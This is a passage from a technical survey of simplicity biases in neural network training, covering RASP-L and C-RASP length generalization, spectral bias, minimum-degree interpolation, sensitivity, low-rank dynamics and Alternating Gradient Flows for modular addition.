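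The result holds because of these restrictions on the weights. Each weight's value can hold only a few bits, so most of the information is in which weights are nonzero. Specifying the positions of W nonzero weights takes about log₂ W bits each, so a network with few nonzero weights has a description of about W log₂ W bits, which can serve as a program for the function. Conversely, Musat constructs a network that stores any given program as a pattern of zeros and nonzeros in a matrix and runs it with a fixed circuit. In the limit, both directions give the same relationship between program length and the number of nonzero weights.

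The theorem concerns the network with the smallest norm, and Musat does not show that training finds this network. The theorem also doesn't support the argument from random weights. Musat shows that if the weights of a very large looped network are independent and random, either the network almost never has a small norm or it almost never outputs anything. It remains open whether random networks that almost never have a small norm favor short programs.

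For small circuits the theorem gives almost no guidance. To store a program of n bits, Musat's construction needs about

n / (log₂ n − 4 log₂ log₂ n)

nonzero weights, compared with n / log₂ n in the limit. The denominator is zero at n = 65,536, and negative for shorter programs of any practical length, so the construction gives no bound there. At about a million bits (2²⁰), it needs 7.4 times as many weights as the limiting formula suggests, and at about a billion bits (2³⁰) still 2.9 times as many.

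The 20,000-bit table of arbitrary answers for the 59-position clock is too short for the construction to work, and the rule for addition is much shorter still. A better construction might handle both, but the fixed reading circuit would still matter at those lengths. Even for very complex functions, a ratio that tends to 1 allows a function with a slightly shorter program than another to have the larger weight norm.

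### A programming language for transformers

Which programs are shortest depends on the language, so one option is to choose a language that matches the network. In 2021 Weiss and colleagues published RASP, a programming language whose basic instructions correspond to what a transformer can do. A RASP program takes a sequence and returns one of the same length. Some instructions change each position separately, and others collect information from other positions, as attention does. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

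In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) restricted this language to operations a transformer could plausibly learn, and called the result RASP-L. Its numbers are small integers. A program can compare two positions or move from one to the next, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as halving them. Each line of a program needs at most one transformer layer. In their simplest model of learning, transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training set.

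The RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and no shorter program fits the training data while giving different answers elsewhere. "What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" tested this by training transformers on short inputs and testing them on longer ones. A RASP-L program works at every length, so a network that has learned the right one from short inputs should also get long inputs right, while a network that has learned a shortcut should fail.

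In one task, the input contained two numbers and the network had to count from the first to the second. A short program can do this by outputting the first number, repeatedly adding one, and stopping at the second. Networks trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100. But when all the training sequences had the same length, the networks didn't generalize at all. Those sequences also fit a shortcut, such as stopping after a fixed number of steps.

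Networks also generalized when sorting a sequence, finding its most common symbol, or copying a sequence without repeated symbols, all of which have short RASP-L programs. Zhou and colleagues could not find a short program for ordinary addition, parity, or copying a sequence with repeated symbols, and networks failed to generalize on these tasks. On addition and parity, the networks did no better than chance once the input was five or more symbols longer than in training.

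### Changing the format of addition

Addition is the most useful case because Zhou and colleagues changed the program length without changing the arithmetic. A transformer normally writes the first digit of the answer first, but that digit can depend on a carry from the other end of the number. In 381 + 619 = 1000, the carry starts with 1 + 9 and reaches the first digit. The network also has to match each digit with the corresponding digit in the other number, which requires the kind of arithmetic on positions that RASP-L does not allow.

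To solve the matching problem, the researchers put a letter before each digit, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7. Digits with the same letter have the same place value. To make carrying easier, they also reversed the answer, so that 91 became b1a9. The network can then work out each carry from the digits it has just written, and the program becomes much shorter.

With the letters, networks generalized to longer sums of random numbers whether they wrote the answer in the usual order or in reverse. But random sums rarely contain long carries. On 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries, most networks that wrote the answer in reverse were perfect once they had trained on sums of more than 40 digits, while those that wrote it in the usual order did not generalize at all.

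A program for the usual order exists, but it is longer. According to the conjecture, networks should be able to learn it if the training data rule out the shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained networks on an even mix of short and long carries, and these networks generalized in the usual order too.

Scratchpads, which let a network write out intermediate steps, gave another test. When the network could write down the running parity after each 1, every run trained on inputs of up to 40 symbols was perfectly accurate at 50. For finding the most common symbol, the researchers designed a scratchpad that looks natural to people but needs a longer RASP-L program. Networks using it trained more slowly and were less accurate on longer inputs. This result is especially informative because scratchpads usually help, so without considering program length we would have expected the opposite.

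Zhou and colleagues also tested RASP-L against polynomial degree, the measure that Abbe and colleagues use. The task was to output 1 if all 20 input bits were 1, but in training the last five bits were always 1. The lowest-degree function that fits the training data ignores those five bits, because they never vary. In RASP-L, checking for a 0 anywhere takes a single line, while ignoring the last five positions takes more code. On test inputs with a 0 among the last five bits, the transformer got every answer right, as RASP-L predicts. They note that this result does not hold for plain networks without attention.

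### Objections to RASP-L

These tests could have failed, but some of the conjecture's success was built in. The designers of RASP-L left out operations they expected transformers to have trouble learning, so it isn't surprising that tasks requiring those operations turned out to be hard. They had good architectural reasons. For example, a transformer may need different weights to halve a position in a short input and in a long one. Still, they admit that some of the restrictions may seem contrived. Researchers also knew beforehand that reversing the digits helps with addition.

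Finding the shortest program is probably infeasible, so in practice a task counted as simple if the researchers managed to write a short program for it. Program length also doesn't exactly match complexity for a transformer, because one layer can sometimes carry out several lines. RASP-L is poorly suited to numerical methods such as linear regression, so it gives no useful prediction for the in-context regression task described earlier.

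*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether having a short program makes a task learnable. A small transformer might well find a short program by chance, but a large one with random weights probably starts with a chaotic mixture of many computations, and training then has to find one worth strengthening. The paper also presents a theory in which some ordinary transformers can learn the parity of all the input bits, even though parity has no short RASP-L program. The two predictions don't necessarily conflict, since a network could learn parity at one length and still fail on longer inputs.

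Zhou and colleagues' conjecture is about a trained network's answers on longer inputs. They do not claim that the network carries out the RASP-L program internally, though they found some evidence that it does in the counting task. Testing the answers would not distinguish between two programs that both work at every length.

### A version with proofs

To prove that a task has no program, you need a more precise language. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses an extended form of C-RASP, whose programs count how many earlier positions meet a condition and then add, subtract or compare the counts. For example, a program can test whether parentheses are correctly nested by checking that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end.

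Their theorem describes an idealized learner that is given the correct output for every input up to length n/2. Among the transformers that reproduce those outputs, it picks one with nearly the lowest complexity score. The score combines the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the rank and norm of various weight matrices, and a penalty on attention that depends only on position. If a C-RASP program solves the task using position in limited ways, then for every large enough n the learner is correct on all inputs up to length n.

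The proof works by elimination. As n grows, the complexity score stays bounded, so the learner chooses among only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm fails on some input, and the learner discards it once training covers inputs of that length. Eventually only correct algorithms remain.

Huang and colleagues also proved that addition and copying arbitrary strings fall outside the class of tasks with this guarantee. Suppose one person has the first N symbols of the input and another has the remaining N. For any task in the class, the second person can complete the computation after receiving a message of about a constant times log N bits. To copy an arbitrary string, the second person would need all N of the first person's symbols.

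The researchers trained transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite-state automaton can recognize. Training inputs had up to 50 symbols, and test inputs had 101 to 150. The researchers found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. Transformers generalized to the longer inputs on all 13 languages with programs and on none of the others. One of the failures was the language of strings over a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e is a b. A two-state automaton can recognize this language, so a short description in another formalism doesn't guarantee that a transformer will generalize. The researchers chose training settings partly by accuracy at lengths up to 100, so the networks that succeeded had some indirect help with longer inputs.

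C-RASP only partly explains the parentheses experiment. The counting rule takes one stage of counting, while the nesting rule takes two, because its program must check a count at every earlier position. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that one-layer transformers never learned nesting. But two- and three-layer transformers can implement both rules, and some of them learned nesting even though the counting program is shorter. That would not have happened if training always found the shortest program that fits.

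### How long the training inputs must be

Huang and colleagues' theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) studies how to calculate that length for a learner that always picks the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For a finite-state automaton with n states, strings of length 2n − 2 are enough. For one-layer C-RASP programs, the required length grows at most with the square of the largest number in the program. The paper also gives a bound for some two-layer programs.

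Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no such calculation is possible for two-layer C-RASP programs in general, because the required string length grows faster than any computable function of program size. To prove this, they encoded equations in whole numbers as C-RASP programs and used the result that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, there is a computable bound, but it is exponential in program size, and in the worst case the learner needs strings that long.

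This affects how easily an experiment can refute the explanation. If a transformer trained on inputs of 50 symbols fails on inputs of 100, a defender can say that the training inputs were too short, and the theorem alone can't settle whether that is true. This defense is sometimes reasonable. Yang and colleagues recount a 2021 experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned 15-digit addition but could not add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30 digits, however, produced models that could add 60-digit numbers. Researchers therefore have to specify the training length as well as the task to make a prediction that can fail.

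*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that determines whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program. Researchers can therefore predict which regular languages transformers should generalize on without having to invent a program for each one. The procedure's classifications matched the behavior of trained transformers better than earlier ones did.

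In one example, they compared strings made of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" with strings made of "ab" and "aabb". The standard expressions for these two languages, (ab+bbaa)* and (ab+aabb)*, have the same length, and their automata have a very similar structure. Yet transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols handled longer strings much better for one language than for the other. Membership in C-RASP predicted this difference, which the length of the standard expressions could not have done.

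## Low frequencies and low degree first

Researchers can derive a preference for low-frequency and low-degree functions from the training method, at least in simplified networks. Program length, by contrast, doesn't determine how quickly gradient descent finds the function a program computes.

### The speed of each mode

Suppose a network has output f(x) and error e_i = f(x_i) − y_i on training example i, and gradient descent minimizes half the sum of the squared errors. Let ∇f(x_j) be the list of how strongly each weight affects the output on example j. One step with learning rate η changes the weights by −η Σ_j e_j ∇f(x_j). To a first approximation, the error on example i then changes by

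−η Σ_j K_ij e_j, where K_ij = ∇f(x_i) · ∇f(x_j).

The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry K_ij measures how much a correction on example j also changes the output on example i. K normally changes during training, but in a very wide network it stays nearly constant, and the kernel approximation treats it as fixed.

A fixed kernel has eigenvectors, or modes. These are patterns of error across the training examples that a training step shrinks without changing their shape. Each step multiplies the error in mode k by 1 − ηλ_k, where λ_k is the mode's eigenvalue, so after t steps

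e_k(t) ≈ e_k(0) · exp(−ηλ_k t).

With a learning rate of η = 0.01, a mode with eigenvalue 1 loses 99% of its error in about 460 steps. A mode with eigenvalue 0.01 takes about 46,000 steps, and after the first 460 it still has 95% of its error.

If the inputs are evenly spaced along a line or a circle, the modes are roughly waves, and the eigenvalue falls as the frequency rises. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the gap in learning speed grows polynomially with frequency for ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero, and exponentially for perfectly smooth ones. The eigenvalues depend only on the architecture, the starting weights and the training inputs, so researchers can compute them before training.

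In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network to fit a sum of ten waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest-frequency one.

### Where the approximation fails

Real networks change their kernels as they learn. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) compares trained networks with their fixed kernels. On functions that depend on only a few directions in the input, the kernel did much worse than the network with more than about 1,000 training examples. On a standard set of small photographs, it did about as well as the network up to about 10,000 examples. *Spectral Reach* (2026) finds that a changing kernel helps networks fit slow modes that networks with frozen internal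 features cannot. Some networks also learn in abrupt stages instead of along smooth exponential curves.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, estimated a kernel's eigenvalues from how much the data vary in each direction. Plain multilayer networks learned polynomials of image data in the order these estimates predicted, even though the networks' kernels changed during training.

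The same formula implies that networks don't always learn low-degree functions first. Suppose the data have variance 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the kernel weights degrees one and two equally. A squared term in the first direction then has an eigenvalue of 1, while a linear term in the second has an eigenvalue of 0.01, so the network should learn the squared term first.

Networks don't always learn low frequencies first. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) describes an input encoding that makes a network learn some higher frequencies before low ones. Frequency also depends on how the inputs are labeled, so it can't rank the frequencies a network might use for modular addition.

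Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, trained models to solve the Poisson equation, which relates, for example, the forces on a stretched string to its shape. In a linear model, each frequency's learning speed equals its variance in the training forces. When the forces were smooth, with variance 1/k⁴ at frequency k, the theory predicts that the model learns frequency 1 ten thousand times faster than frequency 10. When all frequencies had equal variance, it predicts that the model learns them all at the same speed.

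Their dense nonlinear networks ended with about the same error at nearly every frequency. The true solution is small at high frequencies, so the same error is a larger fraction of the solution there. A plot of relative error would therefore wrongly suggest that these networks had learned high frequencies more slowly.

### Order of learning and final choice

Spectral bias is a claim about the order in which a network learns the parts of a function. The error in every mode with a positive eigenvalue eventually shrinks to zero, so the network fits the slow modes too. Rahaman and colleagues demonstrated this order by adding high-frequency noise to the labels of handwritten digits. The network fitted the true labels first, and its error against them was lowest at about the 200th iteration. The error then rose as the network learned the noise, so stopping at the minimum would have given a simpler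 function than training further.

Learning speed can therefore determine the final algorithm if training stops early or if more than one algorithm fits the data. Suppose two modes are identical on every training input but differ elsewhere, have eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, and both start at zero. They receive the same error signal, so the first grows a hundred times as fast. Both stop growing when their sum fits the data, because the error is then zero. The first mode supplies 99% of the fit, and longer training doesn't change that. In the two-bit network, the two weights changed at equal speeds, so starting from zero produced the average.

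### The minimum-degree interpolator

Abbe and colleagues made a specific prediction about this second situation for functions of bits. It concerns the minimum-degree interpolator, the function that is simplest by their degree-by-degree measure, described earlier, among all those that fit the training data. There is always exactly one such function.

Suppose the target is x₁x₂ but x₁ is always +1 in training. On the training data, the target equals x₂, which has lower degree. If the network learns x₂, it will get every input with x₁ = −1 wrong, with a squared error of 4, because the correct answer there is −x₂.

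They proved that this happens in the random features model, a two-layer network in which only the last layer learns. With d input bits, a product of k bits has a strength of about d^(−k) in the random first layer, so x₂ grows about d times as fast as x₁x₂. The network ends at

(1 − α)x₂ + αx₁x₂,

where α, the leakage, is roughly 1/(d + 1) if we ignore constants. That is about 6% for 15 bits, and it vanishes as d grows.

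The theorem assumes that training reaches the solution whose last-layer weights have the smallest norm, which gradient descent does if those weights start at zero. High-degree products need larger weights, so in this model the preference for low degree follows from a preference for small weights. The preference for low degree also depends on the type of neuron. If each neuron squares its input, degree one has no advantage over degree two.

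### Which networks obeyed

Abbe and colleagues tested the preference for low degree in transformers, which no theorem covered, and in plain multilayer networks, using three tasks with 15 input bits. Transformers in which every position can attend to every other learned functions very close to the minimum-degree interpolator on all three tasks. Plain multilayer networks had a weaker preference and kept some of the high-degree terms, more so at large learning rates. Their earlier paper, *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022), also reported exceptions, including the MLP-Mixer architecture.

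Causal attention, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, produced a stranger exception. Abbe and colleagues used 16 input bits and removed the labels that mark each bit's position in a transformer. The leakage was 0.55 when the target was the product of the first two bits and the first was frozen, and 0.47 when it was the product of the last two and the last was frozen. A leakage of 0.5 means that the network outputs zero on the missing inputs and so favors neither rule. In the six other arrangements, the leakage was 0.15 or less. Restoring the position labels reduced the largest leakage to 0.17. The target has the same degree in every arrangement, so degree can't explain the difference.

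The number of irrelevant bits in the input also affects which rule the transformer learns. When the target was the product of four bits, one of them frozen, and the input contained no other bits, the transformer nearly recovered the full product. With a few irrelevant bits added, it learned the low-degree rule instead.

Abbe and colleagues use this to explain why the earlier 20-bit experiment favored RASP-L over degree. They regard that experiment as a boundary case because all 20 bits were relevant. They offered this explanation after the result, but it can be tested by adding irrelevant bits to the task, which should bring back the low-degree rule if they are right.

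In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) retested the prediction with five seeds per task. For the product of two bits, they left the inputs on which both bits were −1 out of training. The minimum-degree interpolator is then x₁ + x₂ − 1, which equals −3 on those inputs, while the true product is +1. In every run, their standard transformer scored 100% on the kinds of input in its training data and 0% on the omitted ones.

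The result was much less consistent on the majority vote of three bits. Accuracy on the missing inputs averaged 60%, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. In Abbe and colleagues' version of the task, where the first two bits are never both −1, the minimum-degree interpolator has the right sign on exactly half of the missing inputs.

Ma and colleagues also reversed the outcome by adding an adjustable mask that steered attention toward the bits that mattered. Accuracy on the missing inputs rose to 100% on both tasks. Building the same pattern into the starting weights left that accuracy at 0% on the two-bit task, apparently because training erased the pattern. They designed the masks with the correct rule in mind, so the experiment doesn't show that a transformer could find the rule unaided. But the mask changed which rule the transformer learned without changing the degree of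 either candidate, so low degree predicts the outcome only for particular architectures.

### Sensitivity

Sensitivity is a related measure that researchers have used mostly for transformers. For a function f of n bits, the normalized average sensitivity is

S(f) = the probability that flipping a random bit of a random input changes f.

The parity of all n bits has a sensitivity of 1, copying one bit has 1/n, and a random function has about 1/2. For functions with outputs of ±1, n·S(f) equals the average degree of the function's terms, weighted by their squared coefficients. Sensitivity and degree therefore often agree, but in the two-bit example, AND and copying both have a sensitivity of 1/2, although AND has degree 2 and copying has degree 1.

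In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a memory) on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. Both learned functions of increasing sensitivity as training went on, but after fitting every label, the transformers had learned less sensitive functions than the LSTMs. Many functions fit the labels, because 1,000 strings are a tiny fraction of the 2⁴⁰ possible inputs. This is therefore evidence about which function a network ends up with, as well as the order in which it learns functions.

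They then used sparse functions, which depend on only a few of the input bits. For the parity of 4 bits hidden among 40, which has a sensitivity of 0.1, transformers trained on 30,000 examples generalized well, even with 5% to 20% of the training labels flipped. The LSTMs fitted the training data perfectly but were near chance on new strings, having learned functions far more sensitive than the target. On the parity of all 40 bits, the LSTMs generalized and the transformers struggled.

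These results fit a low-sensitivity bias in transformers, but Bhattamishra and colleagues say this bias doesn't directly explain why transformers succeed on sparse parity. They suggest that each task may suit a different architecture. Full parity suits an LSTM because a two-state automaton can compute it, while sparse parity needs more states. They also report that transformers did not learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs on two movie-review datasets.

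*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) found a similar contrast between transformers and plain multilayer networks. The transformers did better with noisy labels but worse on parities of many bits. However, they had about 35 times as many weights, and only they were trained with weight decay, so the difference may not be due to architecture alone.

One likely reason for the bias is that sensitive functions need finely tuned weights. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that on long inputs, tiny changes to the weights of a highly sensitive transformer tend to produce a much less sensitive function. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers with random weights are biased toward low-sensitivity functions. Its theory implies that transformers should be effectively unable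 to learn to copy the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the answer, but they do learn it at practical input lengths.

### Choosing between two rules by sensitivity

In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers would learn a target rule or a much less sensitive "trap" rule. They randomly flipped some input bits in the training data but left the labels unchanged, and chose the target so that both rules predicted the noisy data almost equally well. Across many settings, the transformers moved toward the trap. When the training objective was changed to reward sensitivity, they learned the target instead, but only for a narrow range of reward sizes.

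Peters and colleagues could compute the sensitivity of both rules before training, so the prediction could have failed. The trap, which was the less sensitive rule, was also built to be at least as accurate as the target on noisy data, and a small advantage in accuracy may have contributed to the transformers' choice. Rewarding sensitivity changed that choice, but this doesn't prove that sensitivity caused it originally. When the trap was much more accurate than the target, transformers typically failed to learn the target even with the reward.

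The two rules in the parentheses experiment also differ in sensitivity. Of the 1,024 strings of ten parentheses, 252 have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and 42 of those are properly nested. Reversing any one parenthesis in a true string makes the counts unequal, which turns the string false under either rule. The sensitivity is therefore 2 × 252/1,024 = 0.49 for counting and 2 × 42/1,024 = 0.08 for nesting.

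Low sensitivity thus favors nesting at every even length, whereas counting has the shorter C-RASP program. The 270 transformers split between the two rules, so neither measure predicts the outcome on its own. The sensitivity calculation weights all strings equally, but half of the training strings were true. Different weights could change the ranking, so a fair test must fix them before training.

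## Low rank and learning in stages

Rank is a property of the matrices inside a network, unlike degree and sensitivity, which depend only on the network's outputs. The preference for low rank comes from multiplying matrices. When training starts from small weights, the product of two matrices grows mainly in one direction at a time.

### Effective rank

A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are its singular values, and the rank is the number of them that aren't zero. A two-by-two matrix with singular values 1 and 0.000001 has rank 2, although it is almost identical to a matrix of rank 1.

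Effective rank is a smoother measure. To compute it, divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, so that the shares ρ₁, ρ₂, … add up to 1. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ ρ_k ln ρ_k).

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. With shares of 90% and 10%, the effective rank is 1.38, and it approaches 1 as the smaller share goes to zero.

### Why the strongest direction grows first

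Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks that multiply their input by two weight matrices in turn. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix could, but it learns differently.

If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the task splits into modes. Each mode links one pattern in the input to one pattern in the output, and its strength s measures how closely the two go together. For suitably aligned starting weights, each mode depends on just two numbers, a in the first matrix and b in the second, whose product has to reach s. Gradient descent changes them at the speeds

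da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab),

where one unit of time is 1 divided by the learning rate, in steps. Each number's speed is proportional to the other number, so when both are tiny they grow slowly at first, and then exponentially at rate s. A single weight w in place of the product would change at speed s − w. It would start at full speed, and every mode would be half learned at the same moment.

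If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab grows from u₀ to u in time

t = (1/2s) · ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))].

The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s.

Suppose there are two modes, with strengths 4 and 1, both products start at 0.001, and the learning rate is 0.001. The strong mode is half learned after about 1,040 steps and 99% learned after about 1,610. At that point the weak mode has reached 2.4% of its strength, and the effective rank of the product matrix is about 1.04. The weak mode is half learned after about 3,450 steps. With smaller starting weights, the weak mode lags further behind. If both products start at one millionth, the weak mode has reached about 0.01% of its strength when the strong one reaches 99%.

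In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that the formula also worked well for small random starting weights. A network with tanh neurons followed similar curves on the same task, though they expected the similarity to depend on the task.

The network eventually learns the weak mode too, unless its hidden layer is too narrow to hold both. In this example, the network is low rank in the middle of training but not at the end.

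### A matrix on which norm and rank disagree

The learned matrix can be low rank at the end of training if the data don't determine every entry. In the earlier example with known entries 2, 2 and 1, a rank-one matrix fits all three. If a product of two matrices starts from very small weights, its strongest direction should fit the data before the other has grown much, which leaves the missing entry near 4.

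Gunasekar and colleagues had noticed this tendency toward low rank. They explained it by conjecturing that gradient descent from small weights finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. A small nuclear norm and a low rank often occur together, so most examples can't distinguish the two explanations. Arora and colleagues later conjectured that no norm would explain the result in every case.

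Razin and Cohen settled the question with a 2×2 matrix whose known entries are 1, 1 and 0. Its rows are (w, 1) and (1, 0), where w is missing from the training data. Its singular values are σ and 1/σ, with σ = (|w| + √(w² + 4))/2.

| w | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 10.1 and 0.099 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

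Effective rank is highest at w = 0, where the standard norms are smallest. Minimizing any other norm would also keep w bounded.

They trained products of two or more matrices to fit the three known entries, without weight decay. Their theorem assumes infinitely small training steps, balanced starting weights (a condition that matches the sizes of neighboring matrices), and a product matrix that starts with a positive determinant. For a two-by-two matrix, the determinant is the product of the top left and bottom right entries minus the product of the other two. Common random starting weights, however small, make it positive with probability one half. Under these conditions, as the training error goes to zero, every norm of the product matrix grows to infinity and its effective rank falls to 1.

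The proof relies on the determinant not being able to change sign during training. As the network fits the data, the two entries with target 1 approach 1 and the bottom right entry approaches 0. When the bottom right entry is 0.01, w must be greater than about 100 to keep the determinant positive, and a closer fit requires a larger w. In experiments with ordinary gradient descent, w also grew this way, and the growth was stronger for products of three or more matrices.

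This refutes Gunasekar and colleagues' conjecture, along with any other claim that gradient descent always minimizes some norm of the product matrix. It gives weaker support to the idea that training prefers low rank. Every exact fit has a determinant of −1, so a network that starts with a positive determinant can never fit the data exactly and can only approach a fit as w grows. The theorem also doesn't cover the half of random starts that have a negative determinant. Razin and Cohen propose rank only as a "potentially more useful interpretation". *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) extends this interpretation to tensors, which are arrays with more than two dimensions and correspond to certain nonlinear networks. Gradient descent tended toward low rank there too.

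The result doesn't count against explanations based on weight decay. The smallest sum of squared weights that lets two matrices produce a given product is twice the product's nuclear norm. Weight decay would therefore penalize a large w and stop its growth.

### From saddle to saddle

In the two-mode network, the error stays nearly constant for a long time, drops as the network learns the strong mode, and then levels off again until the network learns the weak one. Each plateau occurs near a saddle point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead to lower error. The first saddle point is where all the weights are zero. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle learning.

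*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the idea beyond linear networks. The paper measures simplicity by the number of units a network needs to express its current function, where a unit is a neuron, an attention head or a convolutional kernel (a small filter applied across the input). In a linear network this number is the rank, and in a ReLU network it corresponds to the number of kinks in the function.

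A wide network can act like a narrow one because two neurons with identical weights get identical updates and stay identical. For the network to add one unit at a time, some parts must also grow faster than others. In linear networks, growth rates differ because some modes are stronger than others. In simplified attention, a unit's output depends on the square of some of its weights, and growth rates differ because the starting weights differ. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a weight v that grows at a rate of v². If two such weights start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second has reached only about 0.08 when the first reaches 1.

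The theory predicts that adding units will shorten the plateaus in simplified attention, because the largest random starting weights then lie closer together, but will hardly affect linear networks. It also predicts that making all the modes equally strong will remove every plateau except the first in linear networks, but only shorten the plateaus in simplified attention. Simulations agreed with both predictions. The theory also implies that networks with large random starting weights generally won't learn in these stages, and that tanh networks probably won't either.

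Others had already described very simple functions that networks learn. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues defined simplicity bias as dependence on a low-dimensional projection of the input, meaning a few weighted sums of its entries. They proved that if one weighted sum separates the classes, a network with one hidden layer relies mainly on it. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024), Rubruck and colleagues found an even simpler early stage in which networks ignore the input and reproduce the overall frequencies of the labels.

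Much less is known about deep networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that along the best path away from the first saddle, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, which guarantees only a factor of two at layer 16. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes saddle-to-saddle learning throughout training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

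### Alternating Gradient Flows

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) turns this picture into a procedure, AGF, that predicts what a two-layer network learns next. AGF divides the neurons into active ones and dormant ones, whose weights are so small that they barely affect the output. Every neuron starts dormant.

In the first step, the active neurons stay fixed. The residual r(x) is the correct output minus the active neurons' combined output. A dormant neuron with weights θ and output f(x; θ) has the utility

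U(θ) = the average over the training data of f(x; θ) · r(x),

which measures how well its output matches what is still missing. For outputs that are lists of numbers, the dot is the sum of the products of matching entries. Because the neuron's weights are tiny, their relative proportions change much faster than their overall size. The neuron therefore adjusts those proportions to increase its utility, while its size grows at a rate that depends on the utility. The first neuron to reach a size of 1 becomes active.

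In the second step, the active neurons adjust together until the error stops falling. This changes the residual and therefore the utility of every dormant neuron, so the procedure returns to the first step. It ends when no dormant neurons remain or the network has reached a minimum of the error.

For linear networks like the one in the two-mode example, AGF predicts that a mode of strength s appears at time 1/s, with time suitably rescaled. Kunin and colleagues proved that AGF matches gradient descent exactly for a particularly simple kind of linear network, in the limit as the starting weights go to zero. In other cases it is an approximation.

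### The order of Fourier features

They also applied AGF to modular addition. Most experiments encode each of the p numbers as a list of zeros with a single 1, called a one-hot encoding. Kunin and colleagues allow any list x of p values and encode the number a by rotating x by a places. Given the lists for a and b, the network must output x rotated by a + b places.

Any such list is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the encoding determines the strength of each. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of its inputs. The square includes the product of a wave in a and a wave in b, which the network can use to build a wave in a + b.

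At each frequency, the utility contains a product of three of the neuron's weight strengths. If a neuron of fixed size divides its weights equally between two equally strong frequencies, its utility is 71% of what it would be with one frequency alone. The best neuron therefore uses a single frequency, and its utility is proportional to the cube of that frequency's strength in the encoding. A frequency twice as strong gives eight times the utility, so the network should learn it first. After a group of neurons has learned a frequency, that frequency disappears from the residual, and the network learns the next strongest one.

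In the test, p was 20 and the encoding contained frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network had 18 neurons, six per frequency, which the theory shows is enough. The predicted error falls from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and finally to zero. Gradient descent learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and a simulation of AGF from the same starting weights closely matched gradient descent.

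The quantitative match is good, but the strongest frequency was also the lowest, so a bias toward learning low frequencies first would predict the same order. Giving frequency 5 the greatest strength and frequency 1 the least would distinguish the two explanations, because AGF would then predict the reverse order. The network trained on all 400 pairs, so the experiment doesn't test whether a network memorizes the training pairs or generalizes to new ones.

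Kunin and colleagues' theorem appears to be wrong in stating that the utility has no local maxima except at the strongest frequency. Suppose all of a neuron's weight is on a weaker frequency, and a small amount ε moves to a stronger one. The utility loses a term proportional to ε² and gains one proportional to ε³, so it falls when ε is small, and the weaker frequency is a local maximum too. Some neurons can therefore settle on weaker frequencies from the start. They would have lower utility and grow more slowly, so the predicted order can still hold.

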